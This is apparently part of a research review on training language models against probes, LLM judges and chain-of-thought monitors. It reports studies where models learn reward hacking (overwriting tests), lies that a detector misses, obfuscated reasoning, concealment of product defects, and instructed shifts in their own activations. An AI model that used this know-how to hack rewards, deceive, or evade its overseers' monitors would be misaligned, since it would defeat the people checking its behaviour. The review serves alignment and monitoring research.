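Developers can also use a probe's score to lower a model's reward, so that training discourages whatever the probe detects. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the flagged behaviour, but because that behaviour often increases its reward, it may instead continue it in a form that gets a lower score. Two studies tested which happens. Wong and colleagues penalised cheating during reinforcement learning on three tasks. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe to help label training data. Other researchers have deliberately tried to defeat monitors. Their work shows that models can learn evasion, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

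### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to respond without a chain of thought. Each task had a loophole that let the model earn reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. They ran every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can overwrite the tests |
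| Medical advice | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biographies | Number of facts, share of true facts, quality of writing | The number of facts counts double |

Most of the experiments used the programming task. In the researchers' preliminary study, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its responses before training, but began to do so regularly within 80 to 100 training steps. In the larger study, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, or if accuracy fell below half its original level.

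The ordinary probe in this study was trained on other datasets to detect deception. On programming responses, it caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the rest. Each flagged response lost 3.0 in reward, equal to the reward for solving the problem. In most runs with this penalty, the model was still hacking at the end of training, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

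### Text-level evasion came before drift

The probe read the activations of the model being trained, so both text-level evasion and representation drift were possible. In all runs with the probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already failed to detect. Representation drift followed once reward hacking had become common.

By the end of training, drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). A response that scored 0.60 with the original model's activations would score about 0.36 with the trained model's, which is below the probe's threshold of 0.48. The drift was largest in the layer the probe read, which suggests it was more than a general side effect of training.

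This result is direct evidence that an ordinary reward penalty can lead to drift, even though the gradient does not pass through the probe. The order of events also fits the mechanism suggested earlier for exit rules. Once most responses are hacks, a group of responses to one problem will often contain both flagged and unflagged hacks, which receive very different rewards. Training on that difference could shift the activations the probe reads, although Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

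Fel and colleagues report a more favourable result. In their experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable if no gradient passed through its score, but became much less accurate on reward hacking if one did. Like Wong and colleagues, they found that blocking the gradient does not keep the activations fixed. The two groups disagree about how much damage remains, which probably depends on the probe and the task.

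Wong and colleagues also trained an in-domain probe on responses from their first three unmonitored runs. It was 93.5% accurate on held-out responses. They then used it as a penalty in runs on the same three seeds and on seven new ones. It suppressed reward hacking in both groups, and none of the repeated runs ended in hacking. But drift averaged −0.32 on the new seeds and 0.00 on the repeated ones.

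The researchers conclude that a probe must match a particular training run very closely to prevent all evasion. This conclusion is uncertain, because there were only three repeated runs and the penalty itself changes how a run develops. The result for the new seeds is more useful in practice, because a developer who checked only for cheating would have thought those runs were successful, even though the probe's scores had shifted at least as much as in the runs with the ordinary probe.

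### Accuracy and robustness

A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by correctly labelling each response as a hack or not, then flipping some of the labels at random. A model cannot learn to exploit such errors because they have no pattern. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

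The expected rewards show why random errors can be tolerable. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.5 if the monitor flags it and 3.5 if not. Its average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles. It also solves the problem about 35% of the time, the average rate when hacking begins to spread, and loses 3.0 in the 10% of cases where the monitor raises a false alarm. Its average reward is

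0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Trying to solve the problems therefore earns more reward than hacking. If the monitor's accuracy is a and the model solves a share s of the problems, hacking earns more whenever a is below 1 − s/2. For trying to earn more, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate at a solve rate of 35%, and more than 90% accurate at 20%, the model's solve rate before training. By the same calculation, hacking earns more against a 70% accurate monitor (1.4 versus 0.65), so that monitor compares well with real monitors partly because the real ones performed badly.

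The averages also don't show what happens on problems the model cannot solve. In *Steering RL Training*, one of three runs with a simulated 90% accurate monitor ended in hacking. Hacks in that run received an average reward of about 0.8, while most wrong answers received 0.5, so training still reinforced the hacks. Raising the penalty from 3.0 to 4.0 would reduce the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags.

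Real monitors make systematic errors, which reinforcement learning can exploit. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks before training but misses most hacks of one kind, the model can get more reward by writing that kind. The monitor's true positive rate then falls, and the calculation above no longer applies.

Wong and colleagues saw a similar difference between language models used as judges. Before training, Qwen3 235B and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 judged programming responses with nearly equal accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%). Models trained with a penalty from the Qwen judge later solved 12.7% of the test problems, compared with 19.4% for those trained with a penalty from the GLM judge. The GLM judge also lost less accuracy during training.

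A probe's errors can also help when they follow a pattern. The in-domain linear probe in *Steering RL Training* was only about 80% accurate during training, but the penalty based on its score prevented all reward hacking in three runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating, in which case some of its apparent false alarms discouraged behaviour that would have led to hacks. Three runs are too few to settle this, and the preliminary study did not measure drift.

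### How strong the penalty should be

A weak penalty may leave hacking more rewarding than honest attempts. Wong and colleagues tried penalties worth half, all and twice the reward for solving a problem. At half weight, a flagged hack still receives 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success receives at most 1.55 on average, so hacking yields more reward even if the monitor catches every hack, and the model has no need to evade the monitor. Consistent with this, the researchers found that weak or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking.

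Stronger penalties reduced hacking more but also led to more evasion. Wong and colleagues measured strength as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. If a probe flags 10% of responses at a penalty of 3.0 while the model solves 20% of the problems, this ratio is about 0.3 / 1.1, or 0.27. Higher ratios correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and more negative drift (−0.24). The correlation with drift is weak, so penalty strength explains only a small part of it.

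The strongest setting doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every response lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote wrong answers that received low probe scores. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed in this way. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed under a probe penalty.

A low threshold can cause drift even without misconduct. In one run, the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start of training. The model never learned to cheat, so every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 steps, the share of flagged responses fell almost to zero, with an average drift of −0.2. The probe became more accurate on this run's responses, but when Wong and colleagues tested it on a separate set of hacks, its true positive rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. Training had removed the false alarms partly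 by making the probe less sensitive to cheating.

### Penalty and screening

Screening drops flagged responses from training instead of lowering their reward. With the ordinary probe, screening removed all drift, but the model still learned to cheat by writing text that evaded the probe.

Suppose a group of 16 responses contains 4 correct solutions, 8 wrong ones and 4 hacks, and the probe flags 2 of the hacks. GRPO would assign these values:

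| Response | With a penalty of 3.0 | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Unflagged hack | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Wrong solution | −0.77 | −0.87 |
| Flagged hack | −0.77 | Not used |

With the penalty, training reinforces two hacks that the probe missed and discourages two similar ones that it flagged, so the update carries information about which differences affect the probe's score. Screening removes the flagged hacks from the update, so training no longer pushes the model away from the text and activations that triggered the probe. This probably explains the lack of drift. But the unflagged hacks still count as much as correct solutions, so training continues to reinforce cheating that the probe misses.

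Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every hack from training, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a response as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and didn't solve the problem. A response that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution therefore stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced overwriting and led to more hacks. Unlike a penalty, screening does not discourage the model from producing flagged responses.

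Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained probes to recognise attempts at cheating, whether or not they succeed. They collected 173,561 responses to programming problems from Qwen3-8B. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful hacks scored an attempted hack above an honest response to the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the detector. Training on all attempted hacks raised this to between 96% and 99.8%.

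Using such probes for strong penalties in GRPO reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The probes read the activations of the model as it changed and still detected cheating accurately. This is the clearest success for a probe penalty, but it relied on a large set of labelled examples from the same task. The main measure of detection also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a uniform shift, which would matter for an exit rule with a fixed threshold.

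The evidence is mixed on whether screening or penalties suppress more cheating. In *Steering RL Training*, four screening runs but only one penalty run ended with more than 20% reward hacking, but at equal monitor accuracy the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. Screening can also fail if the monitor flags too much. One run dropped more than half of its responses, so the few hacks that remained had a large influence on each update. The later study shows that screening keeps the probe's readings stable, but not that it prevents cheating better than penalties do.

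### Results on the other two tasks

For the probes on the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned by lowering the threshold, replacing some hard problems with easier ones and using screening. They chose easier problems because, on the programming task, only 60% of unmonitored runs on an easier set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the harder set.

On the medical task, a penalty based on the ordinary probe did not help. The improved version reduced reward hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level seen in training without the loophole. Performance was 1.2 points lower than without a monitor. The new threshold caught 75% of the bad responses in a test set, but also flagged 48% of the others.

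In the biography task, the improved probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 points, while a more capable language-model judge with a lower threshold reduced it by 86.2 points. Screening and easier problems made the probe slightly less effective in this task. The probe caught about 68% of the bad responses in its test set but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. An exit probe could have the same problem if reinforcement learning produces chains of thought unlike those the probe was trained on.

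Wong and colleagues stated in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that better monitors had reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they say only that some interventions reduced it to its level before training, and that none eliminated it without affecting performance.

### A lie detector used for labelling

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct use of a probe. They assumed that most labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, but that a few labellers, who cost more, can recognise lies. The probe acts as a lie detector and selects the responses that the expensive labellers review. This can save money, but the lies it misses still receive favourable labels.

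Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains some background facts, a question about them, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. Other language models wrote the answers. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 5% of the data and used it to label the rest.

They gave a truthful answer a value of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. They then simulated a labeller's choice between the two answers to each question, with

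probability of preferring the lie = σ(value of the lie − value of the truth).

An undetected lie therefore wins 73% of the time. The same formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5%.

The researchers trained models on these labels in two ways. With GRPO, a separate reward model learned to predict the labels and scored new responses the model wrote during training. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned only from the existing pairs, by making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

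When the detector's true positive rate was below about 70%, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their responses. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied 93% of the time. With one that caught 95%, it lied 8% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model. DPO kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic true positive rates. A model trained using DPO and a detector that caught 82% of lies lied 15% of the time.

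The values assigned to the answers suggest that the GRPO models had learned to exploit the detector's errors. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot influence which ones, the average value of a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

On average, a random lie is worth more than the truth, which is worth 1, only if the detector's true positive rate, t, is below one third. At a true positive rate of 70%, a random lie would be worth −0.1. GRPO models lied most of the time at true positive rates just below 70%, so they must have written lies that the detector was especially likely to miss. The calculation is approximate because the reward model only estimates these values.

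Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods mainly to exploration. GRPO can reinforce any new response that gets a high reward. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of responses per question, which makes it much harder for the model to learn which features of a lie the detector misses. Models trained with DPO mostly reproduced the overall preferences in the labels.

### The effect of the KL penalty

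The KL penalty made the most difference when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, GRPO models wrote undetected lies about 90% of the time if the coefficient β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. When the true positive rate was about 90%, β mattered much less, probably because the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. With DPO, changing β had no clear effect.

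These results do not provide a safe value of β for other systems. Cundy and Gleave used 0.1 by default, while both DeepSeek-AI and Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards and how developers compute the penalty. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong regularization is practical for training advanced reasoning models. In their experiments, the penalty also kept the model close to a fairly honest reference model. A reference model that already evaded the detector would not have offered the same protection.

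A better reward model, trained on the exact values instead of the noisy choices, made deception more likely. In this comparison, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before GRPO produced mostly honest models, up from about 60% with the standard reward model. More capable systems might therefore need more accurate detectors, though tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear effect of size.

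Training sometimes taught a model to score below the detector's threshold without making the score useless. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored just below its threshold, but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but would also have produced more false alarms.

### What carries over to a control probe

The two studies differ most in how the probe affects training and which activations it reads.

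| | Wong and colleagues | Cundy and Gleave |
|---|---|---|
| How the score enters training | As a penalty on the model's own responses, or by dropping them | Through labels on a fixed dataset |
| Activations the probe reads | The model in training | The original model |
| Possible ways to evade it | Text and drift | Text only |
| Value of successful misconduct if undetected | As much as solving the problem | More than telling the truth |

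Cundy and Gleave's detector did not use the trained model's activations during labelling, so changes in those activations could not affect the reward. The high rates of deception under GRPO came from changes in the model's text alone. An exit probe that relies on a frozen model to process the text would be open to the same kind of evasion.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of shortened chains of thought resembles DPO in that the model cannot try new text and learn where the probe stops it. The comparison of GRPO and DPO therefore supports the earlier judgement that such fine-tuning puts less pressure on a probe than reinforcement learning with exits switched on. The support is indirect, because imitation and preference learning use different objectives.

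The experiments by Wong and colleagues are more relevant to a probe that is used on the model during training. They show that rewards alone can make a probe's scores drift, which could change when an exit rule stops the model's reasoning during training. The scores drifted down in these experiments because high scores were penalised, whereas an exit rule could favour higher or lower scores, depending on the token penalty.

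An exit rule would probably put less pressure on the model to mislead the probe than either study did. In the programming task, an undetected hack earned the full reward for a correct answer. Misleading an exit probe would save only tokens, as long as the reward includes a reliable check of the answer.

Another experiment penalised a quantity close to what exit probes estimate. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems that it could pass by writing code only for the visible test. They made the model answer partway through its reasoning and penalised it for settling on its final answer early, because cheating answers tended to appear early. All six runs ended with a median score of zero on this measure, but the cheating rate was between 9% and 16% in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other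 three.

The low score showed that the model no longer settled on its answer early, but not that the answer was honest. Likewise, earlier exits under an exit rule would not prove that the model reaches sound answers sooner. Zhou and Tao based this penalty on forced answers, so the result concerns the quantity an exit probe estimates, rather than how activations respond to training.

Zhou and Tao also trained three models with a penalty from an activation probe, and all three cheated in more than 95% of their responses. This did not test a working probe, because they had validated the probe at the end of the model's code but applied it during training to a later token, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. A developer who tests an exit probe at the ends of sentences and then runs it at words such as "wait" could make the same mistake.

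## Whether pressure on one monitor weakens the others

An exit probe, which stops a model's reasoning, reads activations produced by the same weights as the activations other probes read. If training changed those activations to suit the exit probe, it could also disturb a probe for deception or misuse that nobody had trained against. That could be more serious than the exit probe's own mistakes, which only waste tokens or cause a wrong answer.

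Pressure on one probe might weaken only that probe, as in the programming runs where a penalised probe's scores drifted down. A developer could fix this by training a new probe on the new model's activations, provided the new probe still detected the same property. It would be worse if probes for other properties also failed, because a developer who rechecked only the exit probe would miss those failures.

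### Toxicity probes before and after training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether toxicity stays detectable after a model is fine-tuned against toxicity probes. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labelled the responses. They then trained linear probes, each on a different set of 500 examples, to predict the labels from activations in one layer. They kept two probes out of the fine-tuning and trained two new ones afterwards.

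They used two training methods. The first was DPO, the preference method that Cundy and Gleave also used. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest toxicity score was labeled preferred, and the one with the highest score was labeled rejected. The scores came from one probe, the average of ten probes, or the text classifier. In this method the probes read only the original model's activations, so training did not reward the new model for changing its own.

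The second method was fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's score added to the loss:

L = L_LM + λ · p(h).

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the text, p(h) is the probe's toxicity score, and λ was 1. The gradient passes through the probe, which is the most direct way to put pressure on activations. In the runs with ten probes, the researchers cycled through the probes one at a time.

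The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
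| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The held-out probes did worst after DPO with the text classifier, which involved no probe. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a probe. A developer who found a weaker deception probe after training with an exit rule would need a comparison run without the rule to tell whether the rule was the cause.

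Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe scores encourages a model to keep the features the probe uses, because the model needs them to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They did not test this explanation, and a model trained on the classifier's labels also has to distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones. Another possible explanation is that the probe-based runs changed the model less, since they removed less toxicity. Each condition had one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 responses, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four responses.

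They also conclude that retraining probes recovers high accuracy. The fine-tuning results support this. When one probe was used in training, its AUC was 0.942, and retrained probes reached 0.973. After DPO, however, the retrained probes never did better than the held-out ones. In the classifier run they were clearly worse, although the older probes show that a linear probe could still detect toxicity from the activations. The retrained probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from, since 500 responses from a model that is toxic 11% of the time contain only about 55. Retraining a deception probe could be harder still if the trained model is rarely deceptive in the data the developer collects.

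Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994 with DPO but made no real difference with fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz therefore consider ensembles largely unnecessary where retraining is possible, though these results come from single runs and are not conclusive.

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses alike, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Until someone lowered the threshold, a monitor in use would miss cases it used to flag.

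### How far a shift in activations reaches

All the probes in that study detect toxicity, so it provides no evidence about probes for other properties. Geometry gives some idea of what to expect for those. A linear probe with weights u and bias c gives an activation h the raw score u·h + c, which is then converted to a value between 0 and 1. If training shifts h by δ, the raw score changes by u·δ.

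Suppose the shift points directly against the penalised probe's weights w, and the other probe's weights u have the same length as w. The drop in the other probe's raw score then equals the penalised probe's drop multiplied by the cosine similarity of w and u. This similarity averaged 0.25 between Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes. If the penalised probe's raw score fell from 1 to −1, its final score would drop from 0.73 to 0.27, while a probe with a similarity of 0.25 and the same starting score would drop only to 0.62. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so the score of a probe for an unrelated property would hardly change.

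Real training may not push activations in such a simple direction, and two properties that people consider separate may share a direction inside the model. The calculation also leaves out changes in the text, which can cause errors in several probes at once.

Wong and colleagues measured how far drift spread between layers. They trained deception probes on the same data for five of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, but penalised the model with only the probe at layer 22. After training, drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9. At layers 27 and 35 it was slightly positive, so those probes gave the same text slightly higher deception scores than before. In one run, the score at layer 35 rose early in training, then fell back as drift began at layer 22.

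This suggests that a monitoring probe is more vulnerable if it reads a layer near the one under pressure. But Wong and colleagues measured changes in score here rather than in accuracy, and all the probes were for detecting deception.

### Monitoring probes that training left alone

The hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues comes closer to testing for spillover, because it used only the reward probes to train the model. The other pair of probes only monitored the model's answers for false claims.

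After training, the monitoring probes read the trained model's own activations. When the system inserted corrections while the model was writing its answer, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false (precision), and the probes caught 56% of all false claims (recall, or true positive rate). Without the corrections, precision was 88% and recall was 61%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the change in the text alone lowered recall by five percentage points.

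A recall of 56% may look like a steep decline for a system whose classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation. But the two tests differ in several ways:

- **Activations:** In validation, the probe read the original model. Afterwards, it read the trained one.
- **Where claims begin and end:** In validation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the claims. Afterwards, another probe had to find them first, and its mistakes counted against the whole system.
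- **Measure:** An AUC covers every possible threshold, while precision and recall describe a single threshold, 0.7, which the researchers did not tune for this test.

A rough calculation shows that the system's recall and precision are compatible with an undamaged probe. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 63.4 claims per answer, of which 15.8 were false. A recall of 61% means the system caught about 9.6 of these, and a precision of 88% means it also flagged about 1.3 of the 47.6 true claims, a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.94 would have a recall of about 61% at that false positive rate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores the change in how the system found claims. A clean comparison would require running the complete monitoring system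 on the original model too, at the same threshold.

Even a clean comparison would be a mild test of spillover, because training with a frozen reader never rewarded drift. The two pairs of probes also dealt with closely related properties, whether a claim is false and whether a correction fixes it. The result is mildly reassuring about training with a frozen reader, but it provides little evidence about an exit probe that reads the model being trained.

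### Judges that read the same text

Wong and colleagues found more spillover between language-model judges. In the first three runs in which Qwen3 235B judged the responses and the model lost reward for flagged ones, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three held-out judges, which had no influence on the training, lost nearly as much:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
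| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

Some of the judges' loss of accuracy could occur without evasion. Before training, they were better at clearing honest responses than at catching hacks, so their accuracy would fall as hacks became more common. Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of hacks and judged 92% of all responses correctly, so even if every response became a hack, this effect would lower its accuracy by only about 5 points. Most of its loss must come from hacks that were harder to recognise.

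The four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have led to fewer shared weaknesses. The confidence intervals are also wide, as expected with three runs.

The result applies to probes only by analogy, because a judge reads only text and drift cannot affect its verdict. But probes also depend on the text, and a response written in a way that one probe misjudges might mislead another probe trained on similar data. That would be a reason not to rely on a held-out probe that differs from the training probe only in its examples. However, all four judges were checking for cheating on the same task, so the result doesn't show whether a judge of some other kind of misconduct would also have become less accurate, which is the question that matters for an exit probe.

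### What happened to written reasoning

Researchers have more experience with a related problem, in which training weakens the monitoring of a model's chain of thought. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one language model to read another's reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model. When they added the monitor to the reward, light optimisation produced more capable and better-behaved models. Heavier optimisation could produce obfuscated reasoning, in which the model still cheated but the monitor no longer detected it.

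One response was to penalise only bad outputs and leave the reasoning alone. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) show in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can obfuscate the reasoning too. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces both. Their two proposed countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor without hurting task performance in two of their three settings.

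Both mechanisms have counterparts in training with an exit probe. What the model learns from the exit rule could generalise to activations that the exit probe never reads. Rewarding a correct answer with an early exit also reinforces the whole chain of thought before the exit, including sentences that had nothing to do with the exit but would have helped a monitor. If a model often reasons at length about whether a shortcut is allowed, training on early exits could discourage that reasoning because it takes tokens. These are inferences from how the training works, and no experiment with exit probes has tested them.

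Pressure can also reach the reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common.

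If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that read the reasoning would still have detected most of the cheating, but it would have shown a slight decrease when the total had increased.

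Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. Most of the evidence on probes lacks such a comparison. The Google case still differs from an exit probe because its penalty and monitor targeted the same behaviour.

Google and Anthropic have both made this kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical essay, adds that a new model could inherit some of the obfuscation if a developer uses the affected model's reasoning to start training it. Chains of thought shaped by an exit probe might pass on changes in the same way if a developer reuses them.

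Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse such damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a test of a training method meant to restore readable reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. After reading other documents about a monitor of its reasoning, it also wrote less legible reasoning, although no reward had favoured this. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations about a defective product, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After 700 steps of further training, the model disclosed defects more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials. Unlike retraining a probe, this method changes the model itself.

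### From an exit probe to a safety probe

No published experiment appears to have tested whether pressure on a probe that controls reasoning length weakens a probe for deception or misuse. The training needed for such a test also appears to be untried.

The geometry suggests that pressure on one probe would have little direct effect on the other if they read unrelated directions, but the directions may be related. In Zhou and Tao's programming experiments, cheating answers tended to settle earlier in the reasoning than honest ones. A cheating probe trained on such data could learn to rely partly on how early the model settles on an answer. Training with an exit rule could change that timing, which would make the cheating probe less accurate even though the exit probe still worked well.

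Researchers could test whether pressure on one monitor weakens another by adding a deception probe to the three-way comparison of exit rules proposed earlier. They would run the deception probe on the same labelled texts before and after training to measure drift, and on new responses to measure its accuracy at the old threshold. Training a fresh deception probe at the end would show whether deception was still detectable. If the old probe lost more accuracy when the exit probe read the changing model than when exits were random, pressure from the exit probe would be the likely cause.

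## Whether a model can change its activations without further training

A deployed model computes the activation at each token from its fixed weights and the text up to that point. The same sentence can therefore produce different activations, and a different probe score, when it follows different instructions. In principle, a model could change the activations a probe reads within a single response, without the weight updates that caused the changes described so far.

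A model's changes to its own activations could disturb an exit rule only if the model had information about the probe, could change the quantity the probe measures, and gained something by changing it. Most of the research concerns the second condition.

### Instructions to think about a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model had to copy out a sentence and was told either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it or not to think about that word. Lindsey compared the activations on the copied sentence with a vector that represents the word. In every model, the activations were closer to this vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Most models still represented the word to some extent when told not to think about it.

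Claude Opus 4.1 represented aquariums about as strongly when Lindsey told it that it would be rewarded for thinking about them as when Lindsey instructed it to do so. The effect was much weaker or absent when the reward depended on whether the user thought about the word, so it did not come merely from seeing the word next to a reward. Lindsey cautions that the model may be using the same mechanisms it would use to write about the word, and that this kind of control may not require awareness of its internal states.

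Models can also hold the result of a calculation in this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The tool listed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text.

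When the same model counted to five, the tool listed "halfway" and "done". An exit probe might rely partly on such representations of progress, which would make it easier to influence with instructions, but the researchers did not test this. However, they found that the part of the activations their tool describes never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, and that instructions of this kind did not change how the rest represented the text.

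### Differences between models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave the copying task to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They measured how far an instruction moved the activations towards or away from a concept, compared with no instruction. They expressed this shift in standard deviations, calculated across sentences without an instruction. They also combined six measures of control into a score from 0 to 1.

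| Model | Rise when told to think about the concept | Fall when told not to | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.538 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 10.01 | −0.10 | 0.423 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.072 |

The rises and falls are slightly overstated because the researchers took each from the layer where it was largest. Even so, most models could strengthen a concept far more than they could push it below its normal level. The negative value for GLM 4.7 Flash means the concept stayed slightly above its normal level. Monitors often missed a concept that a model had been told not to think about, which is unsurprising when the activations look much as they would if nobody had mentioned the concept.

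Part of the rise could come simply from the word appearing in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can sometimes affect activations almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. However, an instruction not to think about a concept also mentions it, and that instruction had little effect in most of Kowalski and colleagues' models, so the models were responding to more than the word itself.

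Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score despite being one of the smaller and weaker models, and within most families the newer models scored lower. The ability seems to be a by-product of ordinary training. In two versions of the open model Olmo, the score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and rose to about 0.4 by the end, although no stage of training targeted the ability.

Task difficulty is also relevant to probes that stop reasoning. When instructed to represent a named concept while factoring polynomials, Gemma 3 27B could still do so, and its answers were as accurate as without the instruction. The effect weakened as the problems became harder, and on the hardest ones it was no longer clearly above zero.

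Second, no model could confine the effect to a particular layer on request, and the effect was strongest in the deeper half of the network. In newer Claude models, Lindsey found that it disappeared by the last layer. Exit probes that read the last layer, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, may therefore be less exposed than probes that read somewhat earlier layers. This is uncertain because the experiments used concrete concepts such as bread, and models may represent whether an answer is correct quite differently.

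### Learning from a score

An instruction to think about bread names the concept to represent, but a probe's weights don't name one, so a model trying to change the probe's score would have to find out what affects it. To test whether models can do this, researchers have used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

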